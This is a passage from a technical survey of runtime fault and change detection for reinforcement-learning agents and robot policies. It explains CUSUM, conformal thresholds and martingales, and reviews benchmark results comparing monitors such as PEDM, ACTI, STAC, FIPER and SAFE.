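where *I* is the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change. It equals the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. In the example *I* is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs about ln 10/0.5 = 4.6 steps. If a change is half as informative per step, the delay doubles.

The exact result assumes that readings are independent and that engineers know their distribution before and after the change. If engineers didn't anticipate the change, they don't know the distribution after it, *f*₁. They can run several CUSUM rules, each with a slack suited to a different size of change, but they must then raise the thresholds to keep the combined false alarm rate down.

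An agent's readings are not independent, because each state depends on the last one. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes how the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data. His result for CUSUM holds only as γ becomes very large, and it requires evidence to build up at a steady average rate after the change.

### When actions hide the evidence

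An agent's actions affect how much evidence a monitor receives. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that *I* depends on the policy, so a monitor can detect the same change sooner with one agent than with another. The policy that earns the most reward may not reveal a change fastest.

Their example is a shop that must decide how much stock to order as customer demand changes. Always keeping the shelves full reveals a change in demand soonest, probably because a shop with empty shelves learns only that it sold out, not how much more its customers wanted. But full shelves cost money, so faster detection means lower profit.

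*Learning Where to Look* (2026) studies a more extreme case, in which a change alters only the observations that follow some actions. With the broken lock, for example, *I* is zero until the agent uses the key. If the agent used the key on one step in ten, *I* would be a tenth of what it would be if the agent used the key on every step, and the delay would be about ten times as long.

A simple CUSUM rule can do much worse than this. Suppose the lander's main engine is weak, and the reading rises from 1 to 4 on the one step in ten when the engine fires. Each firing adds 2.5 to the total, but the nine steps between firings can remove up to 4.5, so the total never builds up. If the monitor updated the total only when the engine fired, the total would reach the threshold of 5 on the second firing. To set this up, the engineers would have to know which action to watch, or run a separate total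 for each action.

Feedback can also violate the theory's assumption that readings follow one fixed distribution after a change. The policy may correct a mild fault so well that the error shrinks again, or it may make the error grow, as with the pole whose pushes arrived late.

Without models of the world before and after a change, Chen, Banerjee and colleagues apply CUSUM to the reward *R*. To detect a fall, they calculate

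*W*ₙ = min(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *R*ₙ − μ₀ + ησ₀),

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the normal mean and standard deviation of the reward, and η sets how large a fall to tolerate. An alarm follows when *W* drops far enough below zero. A mirror-image rule detects a rise, and the two can run side by side.

### Setting a threshold from normal runs

The theory of CUSUM requires probability distributions, which engineers may not have. Conformal calibration requires only a set of normal runs that were not used to fit the monitor, and it sets a threshold from their ranked scores.

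Suppose engineers record 99 such runs and will accept a false alarm in 5% of normal episodes. They take the highest score from each run and use the 95th smallest of these values as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the threshold.

If a new normal run is comparable with the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in positions 96 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100. For *n* recorded runs and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This works for any distribution of scores because it depends only on their order. Each run contributes only its highest score, so the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs, even if the scores within a run are strongly correlated.

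The 5% is an average over the different sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 999 runs per set, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 percentage points. Very low targets need many runs. A target of 1% needs at least 99, and a target low enough to make half of the alarms correct in the earlier example needs more than 1,000.

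The guarantee holds only for runs that resemble the calibration runs. If engineers recorded the calibration runs in one warehouse and then moved the robot to a brighter one, the false alarm rate could be much higher than 5%, even though nothing is broken.

Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the monitor catches a change. A monitor that produced random scores would pass the same calibration and raise an alarm in 5% of episodes, whether normal or changed. Detection depends on whether the change raises the score, which calibration on normal runs doesn't test. Monitors that predict whether a robot will fail its task often use the same calibration and have the same limitation.

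### Monitoring without a fixed end

A false-alarm rate per episode has no clear meaning for an agent that runs continuously for months. Conformal martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, bound the chance of a false alarm over a run of any length. The method resembles a series of bets that conditions have changed.

At each step, the monitor computes *p*, the fraction of all scores so far, including the latest, that are at least as high as the latest, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed and the scores were equally likely to arrive in any order, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A change that raises the scores makes small values of *p* more common.

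The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1. One possible bet multiplies the capital at each step by

0.5/√*p*.

With *p* = 0.01 the capital grows fivefold, with *p* = 0.25 it stays the same, and with *p* = 1 it halves. The average multiplier over all values of *p* is 1, so under normal conditions the expected capital remains 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches *C* to 1/*C*. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm over a run of any length.

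If a change at the start made *p* equal to 0.04 at every step, the capital would grow by a factor of 2.5 per step and pass 100 on the sixth. A later change takes longer to detect, because the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per step while conditions are normal. After 100 normal steps, *p* would have to stay at 0.04 for about 26 steps to trigger an alarm.

The usual remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The logarithm of the capital then follows the CUSUM rule, with ln(0.5/√*p*) added at each step. Resetting shortens the detection delay but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With an alarm at 100, the first false alarm comes after at least 100 steps on average, so a long run will eventually have one. An operator who wants an average of at least 50,000 steps before a false alarm has to set the alarm at 50,000.

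Scores from an agent's successive steps are not interchangeable. A lander descends before it touches down, for example, and landing may always produce higher scores. Engineers can use one score per episode, which delays the alarm, or use prediction errors corrected for the time step, which should be closer to interchangeable. After a change, the monitor also ranks new scores against the abnormal ones it has already recorded, so if the capital grows slowly at first, later abnormal scores look less and less unusual.

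### Changes that a monitor cannot catch

No threshold makes a monitor sensitive to every possible change. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove this for monitors that score one sample at a time. For practically any score, some changed distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as normal data, so at any threshold the monitor raises an alarm on changed samples no more often than on normal ones. This holds even if the monitor has a perfect model of the normal distribution.

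Suppose a robot normally spends a quarter of its time in each of four rooms, and its monitor scores each picture by how rarely the robot is in the room shown. A door then jams and traps the robot in one room. Every picture still shows a room where the robot normally spends a quarter of its time, so the score never changes. A monitor that examined sequences of pictures could detect the jammed door, but the proof also applies when a whole sequence counts as one sample, so that monitor would miss other changes.

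The theorem does not explain every failure in practice. Image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles have assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this to errors in the models, because house numbers would rarely appear among such photographs. Although no model can make one score respond to every change, a better model could correct this failure.

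*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a related limit on detectors trained only on normal data. When normal and abnormal data may overlap, no training method can guarantee, for every possible kind of abnormal data, that its error will approach the lowest achievable as the training data grow. The same is true in some cases where they cannot overlap. The extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), concludes that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere and should design different ones for different situations.

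Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic for many practical cases. Ruling out overlap between normal and abnormal data is not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite set of recordings is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two. Detection becomes learnable if abnormal data always lie more than some known distance τ from normal data. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a recorded example and reject everything else. It never accepts abnormal data, and its false alarms become rarer as the recordings cover more of the normal region.

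These proofs concern independent samples, not an agent's trajectory, but they help explain why the choice of measurement matters so much. The observations of the lander with the weak engine overlap with normal ones, but its transitions may not. If the fault is slight, sensor noise can make the transitions overlap too.

### Can a monitor do without a threshold?

Zollicoffer and colleagues designed the KL bound, which compares the world model's surprise with a calculated limit, to avoid guessing how large the changes will be. Thresholds tuned for good detection do require such a guess. They tuned the quantile network's CUSUM settings separately for different environments, with values ranging from one billionth to one tenth. The slack in a CUSUM rule also reflects an assumption about the size of the change. But conformal calibration needs only normal runs and a tolerable false alarm rate, so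 engineers can set a threshold without anticipating any change.

The KL bound still sets a balance between false alarms and delay. The monitor subtracts the limit from the surprise and raises an alarm when the result is above zero. The method fixes this threshold in advance, and it may not suit every application, because false alarms do far more harm in some settings than in others.

The measured false alarm rate of at most 1% is too imprecise to establish whether the bound is suitable. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 1% per step would cause at least one in nearly every normal 500-step episode, but a rate of 0.001% would do so in only about 0.5% of them. Engineers would have to measure the rate on normal runs, and could use the same runs for conformal calibration. If the bound fired too often, they would have to choose a margin to add to the limit.

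## How well do monitors perform in controlled tests?

Normal runs can show how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not which changes it would catch. To measure that, researchers introduce a known fault at a known step in a simulator and record how the monitor's score responds. OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag et al., July 2026) compares eight monitors this way on one agent.

### Nine faults on one lander

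The agent is a Lunar Lander policy that averages about 230 points per run under normal conditions. All eight monitors learn from the same thirty normal runs. Each fault then occurs in twenty 500-step runs, starting at step 166 and lasting until the end of the run.

Five of the faults alter the recorded observations after the run. They add noise, set readings to zero at random, shuffle readings in time, shift all readings to a new range, or replace each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The other four act on the simulator during the run, so the policy has to fly while they are active. In one, the engines keep repeating an old command. In another, every movement is 2.2 times as large as normal. Of the remaining two, one enlarges movements gradually and the other enlarges them only when the main engine fires.

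For each fault, the table shows the monitor with the highest AUROC and how long it took to raise an alarm. The "window statistics" monitor summarises the last few observations with simple measures such as their average and spread. The density monitor and PEDM, which scores errors in predicted transitions, work as described earlier.

| Fault | Best monitor | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
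| Noise on all readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings dropped at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Movements enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Engine command stuck | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
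| Observations delayed | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

No monitor is best at detecting every kind of fault. Faults that make the readings look strange are easy to detect, even without a model of the lander. PEDM performs best when the readings look plausible but no longer follow from the previous state and action.

The stuck engine seems to be an exception to this pattern, because the density monitor detects it well despite ignoring actions. It can do so because the repeated command soon carries the lander into unfamiliar positions. An operator could tell from the alarm that the lander is somewhere unusual, but not that an engine command has stuck.

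The weak result for delayed observations may be partly due to how the benchmark creates the fault. The policy received current observations and flew normally, and only the recording was delayed. A real delay would also disturb the flight, just as the late pushes disturbed the balancing pole, which would give a monitor more to detect.

The fault tied to the main engine is hard for a different reason: all 334 steps from the onset to the end count as abnormal, even those on which the engine is off. Suppose the engine fires on 27% of these steps, and a monitor detects every firing but scores the other steps like normal ones. Its AUROC would be 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. A score near 0.64 could therefore come from a monitor that detects the fault whenever the engine fires, or from one that only partly detects it.

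### A high ranking and a late alarm

PEDM had the highest average AUROC across the nine faults (0.874), followed by window statistics (0.839) and density (0.730). But it was also the slowest of the eight monitors to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average, compared with 49 for window statistics. A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, so PEDM's average includes many runs in which it never raised one.

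The cause is PEDM's threshold, which is the highest error on held-out normal transitions. Suppose the prediction error is usually about 1 in normal flight but reaches 20 when a leg hits the ground, and a fault raises the usual error to 4. Almost every faulty step then scores higher than almost every normal one, so AUROC is close to 1. But no faulty step exceeds the threshold of 20, so the monitor raises no alarm.

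Nasvytis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2024. They applied a CUSUM rule to PEDM's scores and set its threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would cause a false alarm. On CartPole, the rule raised an alarm within three steps of every severe fault. On Reacher, PEDM's AUROC for a severe push on the arm was 0.98, but the average delay before an alarm was about 200 steps, the longest the test could record.

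A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when its threshold is lowered. For the stuck engine, the density monitor had an AUROC of 0.919, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps would also flag 51% of the normal ones. Averaged over the nine faults, PEDM would flag 38% of normal steps at that level of detection, and no other monitor would flag fewer.

A short detection delay can be equally misleading. CUSUM was the fastest monitor on the main-engine fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. It was probably responding to something that also happens in normal flight. When movements were enlarged throughout, PEDM had the highest AUROC, 0.927, but took 297 steps to fire. Window statistics ranked second at 0.899 and fired after 27 steps, so most operators would be better off using them for that fault.

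### Comparing runs at the same step

The AUROC figures from OOD-RL-Bench depend on which normal steps researchers compare with the abnormal ones. Many monitors' scores rise during a normal run, so if the normal steps come from the same run before the fault, the steps after the fault can score higher even if the fault has no effect.

In the following invented example, the score rises steadily in a normal run, and the fault begins between steps 100 and 200.

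| Step | No fault | Fault with no effect on the score | Fault that adds 3 to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 300 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 8 | 8 | 11 |

Comparing late steps with early steps in the same run gives both faults a perfect AUROC of 1, because the late scores (4, 6 and 8) are all higher than the early scores (1 and 2). So the monitor appears to detect a fault that it did not respond to.

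Mittag and colleagues avoid this with matched-time evaluation:

1. Run the policy without a fault and record every step.
2. Produce a faulty twin of that run. For a sensor fault, edit a copy of the recording. For a fault in the simulator, start again from the same random seed and switch the fault on at step 166.
3. Score both runs with the same monitor.
4. Discard everything before step 166, and calculate AUROC by comparing the remaining scores of the faulty run with those of the normal run.

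In the example, the fault with no effect has an AUROC of 0.5 because both sets of scores are 4, 6 and 8. The other fault has an AUROC of 0.89 because the faulty score is higher in eight of the nine pairs.

The correction greatly changed the result for the Lyapunov monitor, which measures how quickly the lander's recent path separates from the most similar path in the normal recordings. Its average AUROC was 0.90 when the comparison used earlier steps of the same run, but 0.54, close to chance, with matched times. As a check, Mittag and colleagues labelled the steps after 166 as abnormal in runs without any fault, and the Lyapunov monitor still had an AUROC of 0.81. PEDM's average fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. The density monitor's score tends to fall during a normal run, so the old comparison would have made it look worse than it is.

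Comparing a faulty run with its fault-free twin at the same time step measures the fault's direct effect together with the effect of the unusual positions it causes. For example, a lander with a stuck engine soon flies somewhere its twin does not. The method also needs a twin, which is available in simulation but not for a deployed robot.

The results from Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues in earlier sections came from the older comparison, which treats the steps before the fault as normal and the later steps of the same run as abnormal. These studies started the fault at a random moment, but that doesn't remove the problem, because the abnormal steps still come last. Their AUROC values may therefore be too high for monitors whose scores rise during a run, and too low for those whose scores fall.

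### Predicting forwards and backwards

In a later, larger study, Mittag and colleagues used matched-time evaluation to compare fifteen monitors in six simulated environments: Lunar Lander, Acrobot, three walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of Breakout. They trained ten policies per environment and treated each policy as one observation in the statistics. Runs from the same policy tend to be similar, so counting each run separately would have made the results look more certain than they are.

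The study introduced a monitor called Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), which uses two learned models. The forward model gives the probability *q*_f of the next state *s′*, given the current state *s* and action *a*. The reverse model starts from *s′* and the same action and gives the probability *q*_r of the state *s* that came before. ACTI calculates the contrast

*c* = ln *q*_f(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − ln *q*_r(*s* | *s′*, *a*).

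The idea was to separate faults from events that are just hard to predict. Touchdown, for instance, might be hard to predict in both directions, so subtracting one from the other would cancel the difficulty. The numbers here are invented.

| Event | ln *q*_f | ln *q*_r | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Normal touchdown | −10 | −11 | 1 |
| Fault | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The forward model alone assigns equally low probability to the touchdown and the fault, but their contrasts differ. A fault can raise or lower the contrast, so ACTI measures its distance from normal in either direction. On Breakout, this distance had an AUROC of 0.92, while the contrast itself and its negative were near chance, at 0.49 and 0.55.

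ACTI then corrects this distance for the time step and averages it over 20 steps. Its overall AUROC was 0.958, the highest of the fifteen monitors. PEDM scored 0.917, and DEXTER, which looks for unusual patterns in recent readings, scored 0.905. ACTI took about 1.7 microseconds per transition, while DEXTER typically took 18 milliseconds and up to 117 on Breakout, too slow for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

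Mittag and colleagues recommend using the forward model alone because the backward prediction brought no measurable benefit. With the same correction and averaging, the forward-only version's AUROC was 0.002 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner on average and had a slightly but significantly higher area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged steps are really abnormal.

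Mittag and colleagues suggest that the correction for the time step had already made the reverse model redundant. If touchdown usually comes at about the same step, that correction already accounts for a large prediction error there. The two models also learned from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the second to add much.

The next table shows how much each part of the design contributed. The first two rows use only faults of medium strength, and the other rows use faults of all strengths.

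| Part of the design | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using 1 | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Correcting for the step of the episode | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Giving the models the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Adding the reverse model | −0.002 (not significant) | +2.2 |

Averaging helped most, which makes sense for faults that last. It may also explain much of ACTI's 0.041 lead over PEDM, which scores each transition separately. The study did not test PEDM with averaged scores.

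Knowing the action brings only a small benefit because a frozen policy nearly always chooses the same action in the same state, so a model that receives only the state can learn what the action will be. It can therefore take the command into account, as a monitor must to detect a weak engine, without being given it. The benefit might be larger for a policy that acts more randomly. In an early trial with one policy, Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones and measured a benefit of 0.09, nine times the later figure.

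ACTI's average delay was 11.1 steps and PEDM's was 12.5, far below the 272 steps in the first benchmark. The two benchmarks used different faults, environments and thresholds. In this one, nearly every monitor's threshold was the 95th percentile of its scores on normal steps, so it fired on about 5% of them. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of firing at each step would raise an alarm 19 steps after a fault on average. The short delays are therefore only modestly better than chance, and few operators would accept the false alarm rate.

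### Stronger settings and greater harm

Researchers can vary the strength of a fault in a simulator, and monitors usually detect stronger faults better. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's AUROC for enlarged movements rose from 0.61 at the mildest of five settings to 0.93 at the strongest, with an average of 0.79 across all five. Reporting results only for strong faults can therefore make a monitor look much better than including mild ones. In the later study, ACTI's advantage was greatest for the mildest faults, where its AUROC was 0.92 compared with PEDM's 0.83.

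Raising a fault's setting does not always increase its effect. Before testing any monitor, Mittag and colleagues measured how much each fault changed the recorded data as they raised its setting. This prevented them from choosing settings that happened to suit one method. In four of the six environments, delaying observations by more steps eventually changed the data less. This may be because a running robot repeats its movements, so an observation from a full stride ago can resemble the current one more than an observation from half a stride ago does.

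They excluded these cases and others in which the simulation became unstable or they could not adjust the effect finely enough. This left 39 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment. Only four faults qualified in all six environments: noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators.

ACTI's score of 0.958 is an average over only these four, and three of them were almost perfectly detectable in the first benchmark. The harder faults were still difficult to detect where the researchers could test them. For delayed observations, the best AUROC of any monitor was 0.73 on Lunar Lander and 0.72 on Breakout, and neither score came from ACTI. For the fault tied to one action, no monitor exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot, although ACTI reached 0.89 on Breakout.

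These measurements concern changes in the data, but Danesh and Fern measured lost reward and found that more harmful faults were often harder to detect. On Lunar Lander, adding noise to some of the sensors lowered the average reward from 213.5 to 185.8. Changing gravity from its normal value of 9.8 to a value between 9 and 10 lowered the average reward to 100.5. In all seven of their tasks, changes in mechanics lowered reward more on average than sensor faults did, and were also harder to detect when results were averaged over four monitors.

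A monitor can have a high average score across many faults and still miss the ones that matter most. To account for this, engineers would need to weight each fault by how much it reduces reward and how often they expect it to occur, but they know neither for unanticipated changes.

### Do other groups' results agree?

The same three researchers, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, designed the benchmark, chose its faults and proposed ACTI. Some features of the later study reduce the risk of bias. They fixed the three main comparisons before seeing any monitor's results, and they reported that their central idea, the backward prediction, did not help. They lowered the minimum number of faults per environment from six to four because they could not reach six, but they also did this before testing any monitor.

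*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* independently tested PEDM, DEXTER and a new monitor in 2,000 episodes per environment. The new monitor uses five generative networks that learn to reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Nothing changed in half of the episodes. In the rest, the researchers disturbed the agent's actions or altered properties such as gravity, mass or wind. The table shows AUROC for these changes.

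| Environment | PEDM | DEXTER | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Pendulum | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| CartPole | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

These values are well below those in Mittag and colleagues' later study, where PEDM scored 0.89 on Lunar Lander and 0.96 on Ant. The difference is plausible because this test had no sensor faults and the researchers drew the altered properties from wide ranges that included nearly normal values. For example, the wind setting in Lunar Lander was 0.3 in training and anywhere from 0 to 40 in the test. The results support having monitors learn how states follow one another, but PEDM had no consistent advantage over DEXTER.

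Whether PEDM or DEXTER ranks higher depends heavily on which faults are tested. Neither of Mittag and colleagues' studies included sensor noise that is correlated over time. On such noise, Nasvytis and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.59 for PEDM, and DEXTER did better in 17 of 18 tests. PEDM would rank near the bottom on a benchmark made up mostly of faults of that kind. Aljaafari and colleagues also found DEXTER ahead of PEDM on such noise, but this is hardly a separate confirmation, because their paper shares an author with Nasvytis and colleagues' paper and reports identical figures for both monitors in those tests.

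New monitors have usually ranked first in tests run by the researchers who proposed them. The July benchmark used only one environment, but it is more informative than that suggests because Mittag and colleagues were not yet proposing ACTI and the winner, PEDM, came from another group. The groups agree most clearly that ordinary sensor faults are easier to detect than changes in mechanics, and that prediction errors help detect severe changes in mechanics.

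All of these results come from simulators. The agents in Mittag and colleagues' studies observed between 6 and 45 readings and no camera images, except in Breakout, where the researchers reduced the picture to 128 numbers. The faults began abruptly and one at a time, whereas a worn robot may develop several together. The comparisons also left out the KL bound, which only works for agents with their own world model, so its ranking against ACTI is unknown.

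## Can a monitor predict that the task will fail?

The monitors compared so far measure how unusual a step is, but an operator deciding whether to stop a robot usually needs to know whether the robot will fail its task.

### Unfamiliar conditions and failed tasks

Conditions can be familiar or new, and the task can succeed or fail, which gives four cases.

| Conditions | Outcome | Example | Likely error |
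|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success | The arm picks up a mug as usual | None |
| Familiar | Failure | The mug slips out of the gripper | A novelty monitor misses the failure |
| New | Success | The wall is a new colour, but the arm still picks up the mug | A novelty monitor raises a needless alarm |
| New | Failure | Someone knocks the camera, and the gripper misses the mug | A failure predictor misses it, having learned from other kinds of failure |

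Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports a test in which a novelty monitor made the two errors typical of such monitors, missing failures and raising false alarms. Two simulated robots had to close a box. The monitor measured how far the policy's encoding of each observation was from its encodings in successful runs. With familiar boxes, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs, and the monitor caught 25% of the failures. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in every successful run.

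For this reason, *EqC* (2026) labels its monitor's training runs only by whether the task succeeded, regardless of how strange the scene looked. These labels don't record harm along the way, so a robot that completes its task but bumps into something, as happened in some of Suh and colleagues' trials, counts as a success.

### Consistency between successive plans

A robot policy might plan 16 actions, carry out the first 8 and then make a new plan. The last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, so a monitor can compare them. Agia and colleagues introduced STAC, a monitor that does this, in 2024.

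Comparing one old plan with one new plan would not work well. If a policy is equally willing to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, two randomly drawn plans disagree half the time even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore draws many plans at each step and measures the distance *D* between the two whole distributions. The score adds up these distances over the run:

η = Σ *D*(old plans for the shared steps, new plans for the shared steps).

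STAC needs no examples of failure. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the final scores from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real one. Like any conformal threshold, it limits false alarms only in runs that resemble those used for calibration.

In the box-closing test, STAC caught 99% of failures with unfamiliar boxes and wrongly flagged 7% of successes. STAC works less well when a policy is consistently wrong. In simulated tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off course, it caught only 44% of failures. The agent that keeps trying the yellow key that no longer works would be a similar case, because its plan never changes.

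### A vision-language model that judges progress

To catch consistent failures, Agia adds a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. At intervals, the model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes an assessment of the robot's progress and then outputs "ok" or "failure". This method needs no training on the task and no numerical threshold, but engineers have to write a suitable prompt.

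Combining the model with STAC raised detection of the stalled and drifting runs from 44% to 93%, but it also raised false alarms by 7 percentage points. In the box-closing test, GPT-4o labelled 91% of successful runs correctly when it received video, but labelled all of them failures when it received only a single image.

On a real robot that pushed a chair into place, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and GPT-4o caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The sample is so small that a monitor that catches only 75% of failures in the long run would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

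GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something. The model dates from 2024, so neither its speed nor its accuracy is a good guide to current models. However, *ReAP* (2026) notes that many monitors of this type need models with billions of parameters and still struggle to tell success from failure when the visual differences are small. *ReAP* instead predicts risk from the actions the robot is about to take.

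### Unfamiliar scenes combined with uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar to the policy and its choice of action is also uncertain. A repainted wall should therefore not trigger an alarm as long as the policy still clearly favours certain actions.

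The novelty score uses two networks. One, *g*, has fixed random weights. The other, *f*, learns to reproduce *g*'s output on observations from successful runs. The score is

‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖,

which should be small for familiar observations and larger for unfamiliar ones, where *f* has had no practice. Both networks receive the policy's own encoding of the image.

The second score is the entropy of a batch of sampled action plans. Römer and colleagues prefer it to variance because a competent policy may have several good options. Suppose half of the samples move the gripper to one point and half to another point 20 centimetres away. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the entropy is only ln 2, or 0.69, because the samples occupy just two positions. If the samples instead spread evenly over ten positions 1 centimetre apart, the policy is less certain. The entropy rises to ln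 10, or 2.30, even though the standard deviation falls to about 3 centimetres.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and compares it with a threshold set from 10 or 50 successful runs. The table shows averages over three simulated and two real tasks. The alarm time is a share of the time limit and covers only failures that the monitor caught.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alarm time |
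|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores high, simpler threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score high, conformal threshold | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score high, simpler threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both scores greatly reduces false alarms. The paper's main results use the simpler threshold, which has no guarantee on false alarms and flagged about a third of successful runs. Even the conformal threshold flagged 16%, above its limit of 1 to 10%. A likely reason is that many test runs, unlike the calibration runs, had altered objects or starting positions.

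With the simpler threshold, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Because FIPER requires both signals, it will miss some failures, including confident mistakes in unfamiliar scenes. For example, a gripper might move decisively to the wrong place after someone knocks the camera.

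### How much a clock can achieve

In most of these tests, a run stops when the robot succeeds but continues to the time limit when it fails, so long runs are usually failures. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well run length alone predicts failure by replacing the monitor's score with a count of elapsed steps and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. In one pair of real chair-pushing runs, the success ended at step 16 and the failure at step 48, so a step counter that raised an alarm at step 24 classified both correctly without any information about the robot.

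They also measured how well FIPER had predicted failure by the time a quarter of the longest run had passed, using only runs still in progress. A monitor that uses only elapsed time cannot score above 0.5 on that test because all of those runs have lasted equally long. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
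| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.97 | 1.00 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. It did badly on the fifth, stacking, only because its threshold was set on calibration runs of a different length. Run length alone could have separated stacking successes from failures almost perfectly.

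STAC has the same problem, and its score also grows with time by construction. On data from Agia and colleagues' 2024 study, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00, and no version of STAC or the vision-language monitor was reliably better. On the real chair task, GPT-4o scored 0.95 and the clock scored 0.90, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o's prompt also included the elapsed time and the time limit, which may explain some of its success.

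In a separate test, Li, Fan and colleagues ran the robot policy GR00T for 816 new episodes. The clock scored 0.500 when all episodes had the same length, and 0.965 when successful episodes ended at the moment of success.

A timeout can still be useful for telling an operator that a robot should have finished by now, but it gives no early warning. Römer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem with a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. On that measure, the timeout was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. But the scores from the first quarter of a run, between 0.53 and 0.67, suggest that predicting failure early is much harder than the headline accuracies imply. Agia likewise describes the combined monitor as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them.

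### Probes on the policy's internal activations

A VLA policy computes thousands of internal values before it outputs an action. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network, or probe, that learns to predict failure from these values. It is trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks. Each run is labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when a failed run began to go wrong.

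If *e*ᵢ are the policy's last-layer activations at step *i*, one version of the score is

*s*ₜ = Σ σ(*g*(*e*ᵢ)),

where the sum covers all steps up to *t*, *g* is the probe, and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Another version uses a network with memory. Both raise an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold that varies over the run, which engineers calculate from successful runs.

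The tests covered three VLA policies: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. Averaged over four simulated tests, the summing probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks seen in its training and 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best alternative reached 0.74 on unseen tasks, and measures of the policy's own confidence reached at most 0.62. The probe also ranked first on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. It adds less than a millisecond per step.

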